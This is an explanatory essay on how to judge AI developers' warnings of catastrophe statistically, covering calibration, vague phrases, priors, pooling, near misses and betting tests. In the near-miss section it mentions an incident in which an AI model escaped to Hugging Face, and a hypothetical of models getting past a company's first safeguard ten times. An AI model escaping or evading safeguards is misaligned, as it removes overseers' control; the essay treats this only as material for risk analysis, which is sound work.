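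If the model is good enough, about eleven of the 29 crimes will happen, and the developer will seem to have badly understated the danger. When outcomes are dependent in this way, an accurate forecaster will look alarmist in most years and complacent in a few.

Outsiders rarely know how correlated the warnings are. A rough precaution is to group warnings that would come true under the same conditions, and to count the groups instead of the warnings. A company that has repeated the same warning with each of ten new models has probably given only one or two independent warnings.

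### "Could" and "cannot rule out"

A warning that gives no probability can't be tested until somebody assigns one. If "could" means 1%, it takes 299 non-events in a row to reject that probability, but if it means 60%, it takes only four. Both the developer and the critic can afterwards choose whichever meaning suits them.

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried to fix this for political forecasts. They cite earlier research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. In their method, several readers study a document and, ignoring their own opinions, write down the probability they think its authors meant for each event. Other people, who have not seen the document, then find out whether each event happened.

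They applied this to fourteen documents, including two declassified US intelligence estimates, and extracted 237 events. The readers agreed reasonably well, although one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. Outcomes were hard to establish. For example, one document predicted that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme, and it is not obvious what would count as backing down. When two people both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. For the 187 events with a usable verdict, the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, which is respectable. The readers studied eleven of the documents only after the forecast period was over, so knowledge of the outcomes could have biased their answers. However, calibration was about equally good for the three documents they read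 in advance.

The method is less promising for AI warnings. Only 13 of the 187 forecasts had an inferred probability of around 10%, because political analysts prefer to write about what they expect to happen. Mistakes in judging whether an event happened also distort the results more when the event is rare. Lehner and colleagues estimate from the 79% agreement that each person judged outcomes correctly 88% of the time. If a harm occurs in 5% of cases and observers misjudge 12% of cases, they will report it in about 16%, and a developer who forecast three times the true risk would look well calibrated. Observers would not misjudge human extinction, but they could easily disagree about whether an AI system had "contributed to" a cyberattack.

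"Cannot rule out" is even harder to treat as a probability. It describes the state of a company's tests, so a reader who translates it into 15% is attributing a forecast to the company that it never made. If the harm then happens in only 1% of such cases, the company may have described its tests accurately and the reader may have misunderstood. Inferred probabilities are useful for checking whether a phrase gives the public the right impression, and it is fair to hold a company to that, but we can't use them to determine what the company believed.

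It would be simpler for developers to publish the probabilities they mean by their words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Dawid quotes the panel's definitions, in which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. AI developers would mainly need such a scale for low probabilities. It would need upper as well as lower limits, because "at least 1%" would be almost as hard to refute as "could".

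### Passing the test without knowing anything

Even if a developer built up several hundred clear, independent warnings and passed the test, this would show that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies, but not that it could tell dangerous situations from safe ones.

In the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, the home team won 53% of games. Guthrie and Franck point out that someone who gave the home team a 53% chance in every game would have been well calibrated without knowing anything about the teams. They also invented a forecaster who picked random probabilities between 26% and 77% for all 868 games. Their method gave this forecaster practically no chance of being calibrated. They then adjusted the random numbers to fit the results, which narrowed the range to between 51% and 56%, and the probability of calibration rose to 99.88%. FiveThirtyEight's real forecasts, which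 drew on knowledge of the game, had a 99.04% probability of calibration before any adjustment.

An AI company could do the same. If about 5% of its past models had caused a serious incident, it could attach a 5% warning to every new one. The warnings would be calibrated as long as the rate stayed the same, but they would be useless for deciding which model to hold back. A reviewer can detect this problem by checking whether harm follows 20% warnings more often than 5% warnings. Statisticians use the term resolution for how well forecasts separate riskier cases from safer ones, and the Brier score rewards both resolution and calibration. But even a knowledgeable forecaster may score only slightly better than someone who always gives the same probability. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was 0.236, compared with 0.249 for saying 53% every time (lower is better).

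A developer could also improve its record by adding easier forecasts. Suppose it has issued thirty baseless warnings of catastrophe, each giving a 10% chance. It then issues thirty warnings of minor faults, again giving each a 10% chance, though it knows the chance is 20%. About six of the sixty events will happen, as a calibrated forecaster would expect. Outsiders can prevent this by testing catastrophes and minor faults separately, but each test then has fewer warnings.

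Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it will rain. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could become calibrated by announcing the probability of rain each day. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which two players have finitely many moves and may choose among them at random. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, then a single strategy works against all of them, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one the rainmaker is using.

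The strategy uses past outcomes and some randomness. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, so an error of 10 percentage points takes up to 1,000 days and one of 5 points up to 8,000. An AI developer with a few dozen warnings that take years to resolve could not pass a calibration test this way. The theorem matters because it shows that even a very long calibrated record doesn't by itself prove that forecasters understand what they are forecasting.

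A stricter test can also reject good forecasters. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a strict test that compares two forecasters and checks the frequency of events for every combination of their predictions, with no allowance for chance. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities passed only 11% of the time after 10,000 rounds and 85% after a million.

### Can anyone validate a probability of AI catastrophe?

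The best-known statistical objection to AI risk estimates comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by counting how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do; by deriving it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts; or by pointing to a good track record. They argue that nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened and that no theory predicts it, so forecasters can rely only on their track record.

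The available estimates vary a lot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle such a disagreement, because mistakes about rare events barely change a forecaster's overall score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the first forecaster needs about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of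 getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the first forecaster needs about a hundred million. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

This goes too far as a general claim. The two imaginary forecasters predict different events, so differences in luck hide the small difference in skill. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either score. The forecasters disagree only on the thousand or so events whose true probability is below 1%, so an evaluator could look at those alone. If someone keeps saying 1% when the truth is one in a million, 299 independent non-events will almost certainly expose it, and an insurer with thousands of similar policies can collect that many. But nobody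 has 299 independent, resolved warnings of AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds for the estimates that concern Narayanan and Kapoor.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so somebody who is unsure has a reason to choose a number from the high end of their range. They admit in a footnote that the best number to report is the mean of the range. The mean is also the right number for deciding what to do. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam is probably sound, with a 0.01% chance of failing, but sees a 30% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would make the risk 10%. The overall chance of failure is about 3%. This is far above the 0.01% the engineer considers most likely, but it isn't inflated, and people living below the dam should use it.

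A more constructive reply is to test forecasters on nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that nobody can be calibrated directly on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, giving more weight to the forecasts of people who do well. A tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 identified unusually accurate forecasters, but it is still unclear how far such skill extends to distant questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones, but only those that matter outside the laboratory, and they agree that someone who has predicted several correctly will probably do well on later ones.

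The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models later achieved on three standard tests, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 17 to one. But the same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the evidence is closer to that of a single question, which would favour the experts by only two or three to one.

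Being right about the speed of progress is also different from being right about catastrophe. In another of the institute's projects, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about one point.

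If track records can't validate a high estimate of risk, they can't validate a low one either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that when forecasts are so unreliable. The essay already contains part of their answer, which is that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, so whoever proposes a restriction has to defend the estimate behind it. This is a reasonable way to decide who must produce evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. They also ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind each estimate.

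## What can be concluded from only a handful of warnings?

It takes about 180 resolved warnings to detect that a developer who estimated a 10% risk should have estimated 5%, so five are far too few. Whether a record that short looks good or bad is mostly luck. But even five cases make some possibilities unlikely, and there are ways to learn more from each case.

### A range instead of a verdict

Suppose the developer gave five harms a 10% chance each, and none of them happened. We want to know how often harm follows when this developer says 10%. If the true rate is 10% and the harms are independent, there is a 59% chance that none of the five happens. That chance is 95% if the true rate is 1%, and 17% if it is 30%. All three rates are compatible with the record, so the best answer is a range.

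To calculate one with Bayes' rule, we need a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before anyone saw the record. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works like an imaginary earlier record with a harms and b non-events, and its mean is a / (a + b). We update it by adding the real harms to a and the real non-events to b. This is called the beta-binomial model.

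Under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After five non-events, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 1/7, or about 14%, and a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. Someone who already had good reason to believe the 10% figure might instead start with Beta(2, 18), and a sceptic with Beta(1, 99).

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after five non-events | 95% upper bound after |
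|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 14% | 39% |
| Beta(2, 18), trusting | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Beta(1, 99), sceptical | 1% | 0.95% | 2.8% |

Although none of the harms occurred, the flat prior leads to an estimate above the developer's own 10%. It starts at 50%, which is absurdly high for most serious harms. Using a flat prior here therefore favours the alarmist, even though it sounds neutral.

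With so few cases, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. The trusting prior carries as much weight as twenty imaginary warnings and the sceptical one as much as a hundred, while the record contains only five real ones. An analyst who chose the prior after seeing the record could reach almost any conclusion, so analysts should declare it beforehand, give their reasons, and show the result under a prior that their critics would accept. Sometimes the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.5%, all three people in the table should take it. If the threshold is 5%, the other two should take it but the sceptic should not, and they would do better to argue about their priors than about the five times nothing happened.

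### Borrowing from other developers

One way to get a prior is to use other people's records. Suppose that when other developers gave a 10% chance of harm, harm followed 8% of the time. We could ignore this and estimate our developer's rate from its own record alone, which gives 0%. We could also lump all the developers together, which gives about 8% if the others have issued many more warnings. Partial pooling is a compromise between these. It treats the others' rate as a prior worth k cases, so the estimate is

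(k × 8% + 5 × 0%) / (k + 5)

which is 6.4% if k is 20 and 4% if k is 5. The right k depends on how much developers really differ. A k of 20 means that their true rates typically lie within about 6 percentage points of the average, and a k of 5 means within about 11. With only three or four developers to compare, nobody can measure that spread well, so k is partly a guess and needs declaring too.

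Partial pooling assumes that before looking at the records, we had no reason to expect this developer to be more or less accurate than the others. That assumption is doubtful if this developer is the only one about to sell shares, or the only one that lets outsiders check its tests.

Pooling different kinds of danger requires the same assumption, and there is evidence against it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. According to the institute's summary, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who pooled the two subjects could have concluded that the forecasters had no tendency to expect too much or too little, because their errors were in opposite directions.

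### A century of failed doomsday warnings

John Mueller's argument against the AI warnings of 2026 is an extreme case of pooling. Besides Morgenthau's prophecy of nuclear war, Mueller cites H.G. Wells, who wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand and could not be evaded. He also cites the ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and later alarms about Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller puts all of these into one reference class, the set of past cases from which we take a rate. The class is roughly "prominent people predicting a catastrophe for civilisation, whatever the cause".

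Other critics choose different examples. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming. An essay from the Social Science Research Council likens AI doom to earlier prophecies of apocalypse. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists famines, peak oil and pandemics, and shows how much the number of failed warnings depends on who compiles the list. Its failures include a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The warning exaggerated the deaths, but a severe pandemic did begin within about a year.

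Suppose we accept the broadest class without argument and fill it with 100 predictions, all false. Starting from a flat prior, the estimated chance that the next prediction is true is 1/102, or about 1%, with an upper bound of about 3%. A 1% chance of extinction would still justify expensive precautions. A more skeptical prior would give a lower figure, but the reduction would come from the prior rather than from the century of failed predictions. The class also could never have included a correct extinction warning, because nobody would have survived to record it.

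The rate is also hard to apply to AI. Most of Mueller's examples were warnings of near-certain doom, whereas the AI warning he attacks is of a 10% chance. Suppose the earlier prophets meant 90% and the true rate was 1%. If every warning of doom should be given a 1% chance whatever its stated probability, so should the AI warning. If prophets exaggerate probabilities by a constant factor, here 90, the 10% should shrink to 0.11%. If they exaggerate the odds by a constant factor, here 891 (from 1:99 to 9:1), it should shrink to about 0.01%. The record of people who were nearly certain doesn't show which correction is right for people who are less certain.

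It also matters why the earlier warnings didn't come true. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial that says "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint prevented the disasters, the record shows how often disaster follows a warning that people heeded. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they ignored one, and it is a fairly good argument for restraining AI.

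Using a narrower class, specialists who warn about the system they are building, would change the conclusion again, because such specialists have sometimes been right. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. AI developers fit this class better in one respect, since they also have inside knowledge of their product. But the engineers were worried about a particular seal that had already shown damage on earlier flights, and people who forecast extinction can't point to a comparable known fault.

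Mueller's pool is still a reasonable starting point. If all we know is that an eminent person expects the end of civilisation, we should give that outcome a low probability. Any higher estimate has to come from evidence about AI itself. The pool deserves less weight the more the AI case differs from the old ones in ways that affect the danger.

### Splitting a warning into steps

Pooling brings in more cases. Another approach is to learn more from the cases we have. Suppose a developer says there is a 10% chance that criminals will use its next model to shut down a hospital network within two years. It could break this figure down as follows:

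- an 80% chance that the model proves capable of such an attack in tests;
- if it is capable, a 50% chance that criminals try to use it that way;
- if they try, a 25% chance that they succeed.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10%. The claim about capability might resolve within months, and the claim about attempts might resolve well before any hospital has an outage.

These steps also make the forecast much easier to refute. Five warnings of this form might all be followed by non-events. If the models lacked the capability in every case, the 80% would almost certainly be wrong, because if it were right, five independent misses would have a chance of 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If instead the capability appeared in four cases and criminals tried to use it in two, but both attacks failed, the record would fit the developer's figures well. Someone who looked only at the final outcomes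 couldn't tell these two records apart.

The measure of information that Sadatsafavi and Petkau used for medical forecasts, p × (1 − p), gives a rough estimate of the gain from splitting a warning into steps. The single 10% forecast scores 0.09. The three steps together score 0.435 on average, counting later steps only when the earlier ones come true, so each split warning provides almost as much information as five undivided ones.

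The developer has to publish the steps it expects to lead to harm in advance, because if no harm occurs, anyone can make up a sequence afterward and claim it stopped at whichever step suits them. Outsiders also need a way to check the middle step, since the developer may be the only one that sees attempted misuse. Checking the steps helps least with warnings of extinction, because people who disagree about those warnings often agree on the early steps.

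### Near misses

Nuclear regulators have had to judge risks with very few disasters to learn from. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme for this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC uses it to look for precursors, which are events that did not damage a reactor's core but could have done if more had gone wrong.

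NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains the method. Staff read every event report that power plants have to file and discard the harmless ones. When something happens to a running plant, such as the loss of its outside power supply, they use a computer model of that plant to calculate the probability of core damage given everything that had failed. When a piece of equipment was only out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage during the outage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as an "important" one if it is at least one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one if it is at least one in 1,000.

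At the South Texas plant in July 2024, one unit lost outside power, the reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the chance of core damage at four in a million. That year the plants filed 165 reports, and the staff found ten precursors, one of them through an inspection rather than a report.

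The severity of precursors matters far more than their number. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. From 1969 to 2005, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions. Only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold for the probability of core damage, but three of those had a probability above 10%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. One of the three was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which did not damage the core and so would have counted as a non-event if judged only by that outcome.

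Analysts could study an AI incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's model to Hugging Face, in a similar way. They would list the safeguards that were switched off and those that held, and estimate the chance that the same events would have ended in serious harm. This would be harder than it is for the NRC, which has a detailed model of each plant, built on decades of data about pumps and valves. An estimate for AI would rest largely on the judgement of experts who already disagree. The NRC also receives reports that plants must file. If AI companies could choose what to report, the company that disclosed the most incidents would look the most dangerous.

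A near miss can also support opposite conclusions. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), a study of how organisations learn from rare events, points out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence of both danger and safety. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* observes that safety professionals tend to think a series of near misses means an accident is overdue, while other people conclude that their luck will hold. Both conclusions are versions of the gambler's fallacy.

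It helps to estimate each safeguard's failure rate separately. Suppose that in one year AI models got past a company's first safeguard ten times, and the second safeguard stopped them every time. The first safeguard evidently fails about ten times a year, which is alarming if the company expected one failure. For the second safeguard, ten successes and a flat prior give an average failure rate of 8% and an upper bound of 24%. The danger depends on both rates, and these near misses raise the company's estimate of the first while lowering its estimate of the second.

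March and colleagues describe two strategies for learning from so little history. One is to record more details of a single event and have people with different concerns interpret it. For the Hugging Face incident, that would mean asking how long the escape went unnoticed, who noticed it and what the engineers had expected, as well as whether anyone was hurt. The other is to simulate events that almost happened or might have happened. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) recommends something similar to insurers, because history is only one of the ways things might have gone.

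Neither strategy provides as much evidence as several independent events would. Twenty details of one escape share a cause, so the effective sample size stays close to one. March and colleagues also concede that people can agree on a wrong interpretation, and an organisation that imagines alternative histories may favour those that fit its existing beliefs. These strategies are much more reliable for discovering what could go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

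### Testing forecasters on questions with known answers

If developers have issued too few warnings to test, they can be tested on other forecasts. In the 1980s Roger Cooke and colleagues devised a method for deciding how much to trust experts on questions that nobody can check. The experts also answer seed questions, or calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts give a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

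Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the scoring with an example of ten seed questions. On average, one true value should fall outside a good expert's ranges. Such an expert would have a 7% chance of three or more falling outside, a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more. The full score uses the same idea but also checks whether the truth falls above and below the best estimates about equally often. The organisers multiply it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful. They use the product to weight each expert's answers to the real questions, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.

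One study asked nine specialists what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes. On 13 seed questions, about matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Seven of the nine received no weight in the combined estimate. Across 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, most of which used ten seed questions, only 87 of 322 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold. All 322 were established in their fields, so reputation is a poor substitute for a test. Weighting experts by their scores also seems to help. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that it improved predictions by 43%, compared with 29% when every expert counted equally.

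Ten questions are enough only because they ask for quantities. For yes-or-no events, *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) cites a rule of thumb that each stated probability needs at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. For a stated probability of 5%, that means 80 questions. When Hanea and Nane scored participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, one person with ten answers got 0.20, 0.44 or 0.86 depending on which of three versions of the calibration score they used.

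AI developers could therefore learn and show more about their calibration by publishing ranges than by issuing more warnings. Each quarter, a company might publish 90% ranges for ten quantities, such as how many steps of AISI's simulated network attack the best model will complete by a certain date, or how many AI-assisted breaches a regulator will record. After a year it would have 40 results. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of eight or more results falling outside them would be only 4%. If the ranges contained the true value just 75% of the time, that chance would be 82%, so a single year of forecasts would usually reveal the overconfidence.

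The questions have to be close to the subject of the warnings. Colson and Cooke exclude general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their answers don't predict their performance in their own field. The company also shouldn't know or control the answers, which rules out its own unpublished test results.

### Does short-term skill carry over?

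Even accuracy on closely related questions may not show who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views of existential risk.

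This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Excluding the general public, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect. Many of the questions were also unrelated to AI. Nobody has yet shown whether short-term skill carries over.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such questions to test warnings. The institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change will look skilful until the first disaster, and a few quiet years aren't enough to tell that person from an expert. The rule would have missed AI systems' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which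 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Another reason for doubt is that forecasting next year's test scores mostly requires extending a trend, while forecasting a catastrophe requires knowing where the trend stops being predictive. A developer that forecasts test scores well therefore deserves only modest trust when it forecasts a catastrophe, though doing badly on test scores is a reason to distrust its other numbers.

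### Checking the record after every case

Outsiders won't want to wait years before checking a developer's record, but an ordinary significance test requires them to fix the number of cases in advance. If a critic tests the record after each new case and stops as soon as the result looks bad, the chance of wrongly condemning a good forecaster grows with each test and rises above the intended 5%.

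*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with e-values, which are easiest to understand as bets. A critic starts with $1 and bets against the developer's stated probability, at odds that would be fair if that probability were right. The critic then stakes the whole total again on each new case. If the developer is right, the critic can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the total. The critic can therefore reject the developer's probabilities as soon as the total reaches $20. In general, the target is $1 divided by the accepted risk of error.

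For a simple forecast, each outcome multiplies the critic's money by the likelihood ratio. If the developer puts the chance of harm at 10% and the critic puts it at 2%, a non-event multiplies the money by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and a harm multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. The next table follows that bet through five non-events, alongside a bet on five claims about capability, each of which the developer gives an 80% chance and the critic 40%. In the second bet, a miss triples the critic's money and a success halves it.

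| Case | Harm (developer says 10%) | Critic's money | Capability (developer says 80%) | Critic's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not happen | $1.09 | Did not appear | $3.00 |
| 2 | Did not happen | $1.19 | Did not appear | $9.00 |
| 3 | Did not happen | $1.29 | Appeared | $4.50 |
| 4 | Did not happen | $1.41 | Did not appear | $13.50 |
| 5 | Did not happen | $1.53 | Did not appear | $40.50 |

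The critic can reject the capability forecasts after the fifth case. On the harm forecasts, the critic is still far below $20 and would need 36 non-events in a row to reach it. A single harm would cancel the gains from about nineteen non-events.

A bolder critic who says the harms are impossible would need only 29 non-events, the same number as in the ordinary test. But one harm would reduce that critic's money to zero, and no later run of non-events could restore it. Critics who are unsure can split the first dollar, betting half that the developer exaggerates the danger and half that the developer understates it.

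The critic must choose each bet before the outcome is known, and the critic's money is counted from the first case, so nobody can select only a favorable part of the record. The 5% guarantee also requires each stated probability to be right given the outcomes so far. Warnings that share a cause break this condition if the developer leaves the later probabilities unchanged. If the first of ten related warnings about hacking is followed by no attack, the developer should be free to lower the probabilities for the other nine, and the critic should then bet against the new figures.

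## When is the outcome fair evidence about the person who warned?

The betting test uses outcomes as evidence about a developer's probabilities. Outcomes can also be evidence about whether the developer examined the danger carefully and described it honestly. The advice to ignore outcomes works best when everybody can see what the decision maker saw. Anyone who doubts the mechanic's warning, for example, can look at the brake pads. But when a company warns about a model because of tests it hasn't published, outsiders can't inspect its reasons. If they also ignore what happened next, they have little to judge by except the company's word.

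### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, accept this argument. They divide information about a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, and in the cases they consider it includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

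If the decision maker and the person judging the decision have the same information about the odds, the outcome is irrelevant. That is why everybody in the bypass experiment was told that 8% of patients die. But if the decision maker had private information, the outcome is a clue to what it was. Suppose a company says its new model is dangerous, and the public knows nothing about the tests. If harm follows, the company probably did find something alarming in its tests. If no harm follows, it becomes a little more likely that the company found nothing much.

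According to Baron and Hershey, judging by outcomes is often appropriate when the decision maker knew much more than the judge and the judge has little other evidence. They think this is especially true when decision makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew.

AI developers often fit this description. A developer knows which tests it ran, which results it left out of the announcement and what its engineers thought of them, while outsiders may see only a summary. The developer may also have a motive to mislead, since a warning can attract investors or drive away customers. These are reasons not to rely entirely on a company's own account of its evidence, though they don't show that any particular company is lying.

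The argument is weaker for warnings based on public reasoning. If somebody's estimate of extinction risk comes mainly from arguments that anyone can read, they have little private information for an outcome to reveal, and critics can examine the arguments directly. Baron and Hershey also point out that an outcome is not evidence of the decision maker's values. For example, a year without an accident doesn't show whether a company cares more about safety or sales.

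### Is this a fallacy?

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used the same point to criticise other researchers. They argued that an outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" whenever the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. So an experiment that doesn't tell participants what the decision maker knew can't show that they are biased if they judge by the outcome. "Ought to have" matters for AI companies because a developer that skipped an obvious test is at fault even though it has no private results to hide.

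Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. For example, it is a fallacy to argue that rain makes the pavement wet, the pavement is wet, and so it must have rained, because somebody may have been washing a car. In the probabilistic version, bad decisions tend to end badly, this decision ended badly, and so it was probably bad.

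An invented example shows the limits of the objection. Suppose 5% of a company's decisions are bad, and that harm follows 40% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 20 bad ones and 95 good ones end in harm, so a decision that ends in harm has a 17% chance (20 in 115) of having been bad. Concluding that it was probably bad would be a fallacy. But it is more than three times as likely to have been bad as a decision whose outcome is unknown, and Hershey and Baron need only this weaker claim.

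Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether doing so is a bias. This seems right, because anyone who gives public warnings needs to know how people will react to a false alarm, whether or not the reaction is rational.

The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico brought the argument into law in *Finding Error* (2003). He argues that it is always irrational to use the outcome to work out what you would have predicted without it, but that it can be rational to use it to work out what somebody else knew. This holds if they may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to tell you everything. A search of the large literature on hindsight bias in law found only two acknowledgements of this rational use, both in footnotes.

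Sanchirico warns that experiments that don't allow for it may overstate the bias. For example, some jurors in the Duluth drawbridge study may have suspected that the city knew more about its river than came out at trial. This objection applies less to the bypass study, because it gave people the odds.

### Hindsight evidence

In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), an American appeals court had to decide whether a jury should learn that a driver shot dead by a police officer had been unarmed. The officer, who was looking for a robber, had approached the car and ordered the two men inside to raise their hands. He fired after the driver reached into his coat in what the officer later called a "quick movement". The majority held that the jury should not learn the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges replied that this fact could help the jury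 decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) begins with this case and proposes a general test. An outcome is evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. A man without a gun is presumably less likely to move as if he were drawing one, so the absence of a gun is some evidence against the officer's story. It doesn't prove that the officer lied, since unarmed people also make sudden movements.

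The essay illustrates the test with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Someone who knows only that a decision turned out badly should raise their estimate of the chance that it was bad from 50% to 75%. If it turned out well, they should lower that estimate to 25%.

Wittlin also describes a case in which the outcome should not count. A father who manages his children's savings bets half the money on black at roulette. Everybody knows that the chance of losing is 52.6%, so the jury learns nothing about the odds from whether he wins or loses. It only has to decide whether a prudent person would accept those odds.

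If a developer warns that a harm has a 5% chance of happening and it doesn't happen, the outcome is slight evidence about whether 5% was a fair estimate from the developer's tests. It isn't evidence about whether a 5% chance was worth acting on, because that depends on how much precautions would cost and how large the loss would be.

### Careful and careless warners

Suppose two kinds of people warn about a certain type of harm. Careful warners study the evidence, and 20% of their warnings come true. Careless warners hardly look at it, and only 2% of theirs do. Someone gives a warning, and we can't tell which kind of warner they are.

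If 20% of careful warners' alarms come true and 2% of careless warners' do, the likelihood ratio when the harm doesn't happen is 0.80 / 0.98, or 0.82, and a 50% chance that the warner is careful falls to 45%. When the harm does happen, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.02, or 10, and the chance rises to 91%. It takes between 11 and 12 non-events to cancel one occurrence. For a rarer harm, with rates of 2% and 0.2%, it takes about 127.

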